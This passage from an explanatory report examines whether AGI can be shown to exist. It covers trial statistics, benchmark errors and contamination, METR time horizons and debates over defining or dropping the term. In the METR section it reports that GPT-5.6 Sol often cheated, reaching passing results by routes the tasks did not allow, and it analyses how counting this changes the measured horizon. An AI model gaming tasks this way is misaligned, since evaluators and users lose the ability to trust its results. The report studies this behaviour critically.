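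| Obsolescence criterion | no | people still do most practical work |
| Metaculus' "weakly general" AI | untested | no public result covers all four tests |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | undecided | the bet runs until the end of 2027 |
| Mollick's definition | untested | he judged Claude Fable 5.2, not Astra |

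## Can any test show that AGI has been achieved?

Running the missing tests on GPT-6 Astra might still not settle whether it is AGI. A test covers only a small part of the work that most definitions include, and its scores may be wrong. Even people who accept the scores may disagree about whether the system is AGI.

### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose a definition requires a system to fail at fewer than 1% of the tasks in an occupation. An examiner draws tasks at random, and the system succeeds at every one. If its true failure rate were ε, the chance of n successes in a row would be:

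(1 − ε)^n

A system that fails 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a mistake, so a perfect record over 100 tasks is only weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The chance falls to 5% at about 300 tasks, so an examiner who sees no failures in that many can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

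GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation. A model that did all 30 perfectly might still fail at nearly 10% of such tasks. OpenAI had experts grade an average of only five tasks per occupation, and a model that did all five perfectly might fail at as many as 45%.

Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of 1,000 occupations would take about 300,000 trials. GDPval's comparisons took roughly an hour each to grade, and at that rate grading the trials would take 150 people a year. Drawing 300 tasks from all the occupations together would show only that the overall failure rate was below 1%. A system could fail every task in nine occupations and still have an overall failure rate of 0.9%.

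A rule that allows no failures would also reject good systems. A system that fails at 0.1% of tasks, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. It would probably fail at least once in about 260 of the 1,000 occupations. The examiner could allow one failure per occupation, but would then need about 470 trials in each to support the same conclusion.

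Definitions that use the word "most" are easier to test. If the examiner picked 100 occupations at random and the system met the standard in 60 of them, that would be good evidence that it could do more than half of all occupations. This would take about 30,000 trials, which a large company or a government could afford.

All these figures depend on the sample resembling the work the system will face. Adding more bookkeeping tasks from 2025 would not test how the system handles a tax introduced in 2027.

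### The theorems in *The Relativity of AGI*

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that this dependence on the choice of tasks is unavoidable. It defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task occurs, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as time and computing. An agent must meet nine requirements, including succeeding at a wide range of tasks, adapting to new ones, and continuing to work when conditions change slightly.

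His first theorem is that the same agent can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. To prove it, he gives all the weight to a task the agent does well, then all the weight to one it does badly. This is correct but unsurprising. Realistic differences in the mix can also matter a great deal. A system that succeeds at 99% of desk tasks and 20% of care tasks has an overall success rate of 91% if care makes up a tenth of the work, and 60% if it makes up half.

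Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from being AGI, provided there is at least one task it fails. His proof doesn't support this, because the weight it moves to a failed task has to exceed the share of failures that the standard tolerates. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at that limit. If the standard tolerates 5% and the agent currently fails at 1%, about 4% of the work would have to change to tasks it cannot do before it stopped qualifying.

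Another theorem states that no finite set of observations can determine whether an agent is AGI for every possible mix of tasks with a worst-case error below 50%. The proof relies on the chance that the examiner never sees the agent fail, which is again (1 − ε)^n. If the agent fails at 10% of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is about one in 50 trillion, so the proof fails. Only agents close to the pass mark are hard to classify. If the pass mark is a 5% failure rate, reliably distinguishing an agent at 4.9% from one at 5.1% would take more than 100,000 trials.

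The undecidability result uses Rice's theorem (1953). Under this theorem, no program can inspect the code of any other program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has a particular property, even one as simple as "never prints the word *cat*". Majumdar treats being AGI as such a property and concludes that no program, including the AI system itself, can certify it.

Majumdar's result rules out a certifier that is always right about every possible agent. An examiner needs only to assess one particular system and can accept a small chance of error, as doctors do in a drug trial. Majumdar's resource budget also weakens the result. If every agent has to stop within a fixed time and the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could in principle run the agent on all of them.

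Majumdar infers that an AI system cannot improve itself by a method that requires it to certify its successors as AGI. It could instead keep whichever version did better on a large set of tests, as human developers do. The useful part of his paper is the requirement to state the tasks, their frequency and the budget before claiming that something is AGI.

### Wrong answers and leaked questions

Even a well-chosen sample of problems is of little use if the marking is wrong. If the answer key is wrong for one problem in ten, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly will score 90%. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

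SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, with automatic tests that check the model's code. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the failures that seemed to show the limits of AI were therefore caused by faulty tests.

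OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training, which raises their scores. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 40% of the questions and can solve half of the others. It scores 70%, although it would solve only 50% of a new set.

Keeping the questions private reduces this problem but makes errors harder for outsiders to find. One solution is to let independent experts audit the questions in confidence, then publish them once the test is no longer in use.

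In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who claim AGI has been achieved mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. This objection concerns construct validity, so correcting a benchmark's answer key would not answer it. For example, even a mathematics test without errors would not show whether a system could manage a difficult client.

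### METR's time horizons

METR tries to express ability in more practical terms. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the agent can run. An agent with a four-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

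Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success double each time the task becomes half as long. Its odds are then 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, so its 80% horizon is one hour. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes. A firm therefore learns little from the four-hour figure about whether it could leave the agent unsupervised for an afternoon.

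The estimates are also uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol created a different problem because it often cheated, meaning that it tried to get a passing result by a route the task did not allow. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
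|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

Excluding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

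How to count cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. An employer who asked for working software and got a trick would call it a failure, so 11.3 hours is the most relevant figure for the obsolescence criterion. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. If the definition is based on what a system could do, counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability, and counting every one as a success may overstate it. The examiner would do better to close the loophole and run the task again.

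### Why better evidence may not end the dispute

Even with a perfect test, people might disagree about what it showed. W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, mentioned earlier, applies to terms in politics, art and morality. Two people can agree about a country's elections, courts and newspapers but disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares more about elections and the other about courts. More facts about the country won't settle their disagreement.

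*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI partly fits this description. It leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, which is that rival groups recognise a shared example of the concept. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it is general.

Disputes about AGI should also be easier to resolve than disputes about democracy, because people can replace the term with what they mean by it. If Shane Legg says "a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do" instead of "AGI", and someone else says "a system that outperforms people at most paid work", they may have nothing left to argue about. They would still have a reason to fight over the word if money, regulation or prestige depended on it.

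### A procedure for judging claims

The same paper, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a procedure for judging whether a definition is fit to settle public claims. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Testability: whether different examiners could apply the definition and agree on the result.
- Breadth: whether it fixes a wide range of tasks in advance, or requires success on unfamiliar ones.
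- Autonomy: whether it makes clear if a system has to act on its own. Either answer is acceptable.
- Comparator: whether it specifies the people or standard that the system has to match.
- Stability: whether changes to the test leave a record and apply only to later results.

These are Aguilera Briones's ratings:

| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparator | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
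| Better than people at many cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet | high | high | partial | high | partial |

The procedure has no total score because a total would hide the differences between the criteria. It also includes an audit of who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, who can check or challenge that decision, and who can change the rules. A company that profits from AGI might still write a good definition, but the public would have reason to want someone else to apply it.

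Aguilera Briones applies the procedure to a typical claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim holds if AGI only requires doing well on a chosen set of tasks. It fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also compares AI with a well-educated adult but requires all ten abilities. The claim therefore seems to meet a demanding standard when it meets only an easier one. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge it until its supporters specify the tasks, the comparator and who certifies the result.

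The evidence in this example is partly out of date now that leading models have far exceeded the 24% it cites as the best score in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition. The criticism of the claim still holds, because it concerns missing details and not the scores.

Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings, and acknowledges that independent raters might disagree. The "high" rating for the testability of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition seems generous, since two examiners could reach different totals. The criteria also suit only one purpose. A government that wanted an early warning of dangerous AI might prefer a cruder definition, even if it raised some false alarms.

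Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that use definitions written elsewhere. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive only about 1.12% of investment in AI. They have little influence over the standards that foreign companies and institutes set. Aguilera Briones argues that each country should be able to examine a borrowed definition of AGI, challenge it and refuse later changes, but does not suggest that each should write its own.

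### Proposals to stop using the term

Others would rather drop the term "AGI" than find better ways to judge whether it has been achieved. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the differences between its definitions used to matter less. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system would have met most of the definitions at about the same time. Because AI's capabilities are uneven, a system may meet one definition many years before another.

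Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which people can point to from far away without caring exactly where its edges are. The term "AGI" was useful in the same way when all AI was narrow. Today's systems are inside the cloud, as they exceed some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. One person may now use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 model with tools, while another means AI that could run civilisation without people. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but below human level in most ways.

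She suggests naming the event one expects to change the world, such as AI doing all AI research, adapting as well as people do, or no longer needing people to supply its energy and chips. This would make many conversations clearer, but some of her replacements need defining just as much as "AGI" does. "As adaptable as humans", for example, doesn't specify which humans, what they are adapting to or how quickly.

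In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly that AGI is unlike the first nuclear weapons, whose explosions were unmistakable and had immediate effects on war and politics. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and to have no such immediate effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

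Narayanan and Kapoor see a flaw in each of three kinds of definition. Whether a system meets a definition based on economic impact depends on the world as well as the AI. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run experiments on patients. Definitions based on humanlike understanding need evidence about a system's inner workings that nobody knows how to obtain. Definitions based on behaviour lead developers to improve benchmark scores without necessarily making the system useful. They conclude that AGI will be recognisable only in retrospect, after it has spread through the economy, which they expect to take decades.

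A system's capability is what it can do when someone sets it a task, while its power depends on what people let it control. Two identical models have the same capability, but the one with access to a company's bank account has more power. A regulator who knew that a model was AGI would still not know whether it had that kind of access.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for economic effects but weaker for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. A single AI system could do serious harm, or greatly speed up its developer's research, before most firms had used it. They accept that AI might be able to improve itself rapidly and that early warning would be important. But they reply that AGI is the wrong warning sign, since a system could be AGI without being close to rapid self-improvement, or the reverse, which is a good reason to test for self-improvement directly.

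Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are mainly concerned with how the term "AGI" affects research. They argue that it gives a false impression that researchers share a goal, and that vague goals make claims hard to refute. If someone announces "progress towards AGI" after a model's score rises by five points, no result could clearly prove them wrong. They also describe a "generality debt", in which developers put off deciding what a system is for because it is supposed to do everything. A hospital that buys such a system still has to find out whether it can read the hospital's own scans safely.

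They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more disciplines and the people AI affects. If the field insists on a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better aim than AGI for most purposes, but it is no more specific, and people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as about intelligence.

### Reasons to keep it

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that AGI needs better definitions and could remain a good goal. Google DeepMind's levels, for example, separate several disagreements that earlier definitions mixed together. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cannot rule out that such work will succeed, but they doubt that it can overcome the hype around the term.

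A vague word can still be useful. Toner herself gives "life" and "justice" as examples. Biologists study living things without agreeing about whether viruses are alive, and they seldom need to settle the question. Similarly, a reader who sees the term "AGI" knows roughly what a book or a research group is about.

Dropping the term "AGI" might also achieve little. Toner notes that after ChatGPT people began to speak of "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is hardly clearer. She recommends "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, but one of her readers replied that people were already defining that word in misleading ways. As long as companies say they are building AGI, critics also need the word to ask what the companies mean by it and whether they have built it.

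It therefore seems reasonable to keep "AGI" as the name of a subject but not to let a law, a contract or a safety decision depend on the term alone. Each of those needs a specific test, applied by someone other than the developer.

### Are people moving the goalposts?

People who believe that AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, that is, of demanding something harder each time AI passes a test. Sometimes sceptics do this because the result has taught them that the test was a poor one. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but Deep Blue beat the world champion without it, and researchers were right to conclude that chess was a poor test.

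Sceptics who say that AGI must be able to learn to solve unforeseen problems are repeating an old requirement. Goertzel and Pennachin included it in their 2007 definition, which supports the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that flexibility has historically been central to AGI. But Gubrud's 1997 definition put more weight on the jobs a machine could do, so flexibility was not the only early criterion.

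People can also loosen the definition of AGI to make it easier to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companies have large incentives to declare some future system AGI, because their promises to investors may depend on it. An executive who loosens the definition just before a product launch is moving the goalposts, as is a critic who tightens it just afterwards.

When a critic rejects a test that a system has passed, their conduct often shows whether they have learned from the result or are arguing in bad faith. Someone who has learned from it can explain what the test failed to measure and give an example of ordinary work at which the system still fails. They also leave the old result on record and say in advance what would change their mind. ARC Prize does much of this when it replaces a test, although scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. A critic who finds a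 new objection after every success and never names a result that would be enough has made the claim "this is not AGI" impossible to refute.

Toby Walsh's promise to eat his hat could become a fair test. He would need to publish a list now of trivial tasks he thinks eight-year-olds can do and Astra can't, have some children try them, and agree to accept the next model's results on the same list.
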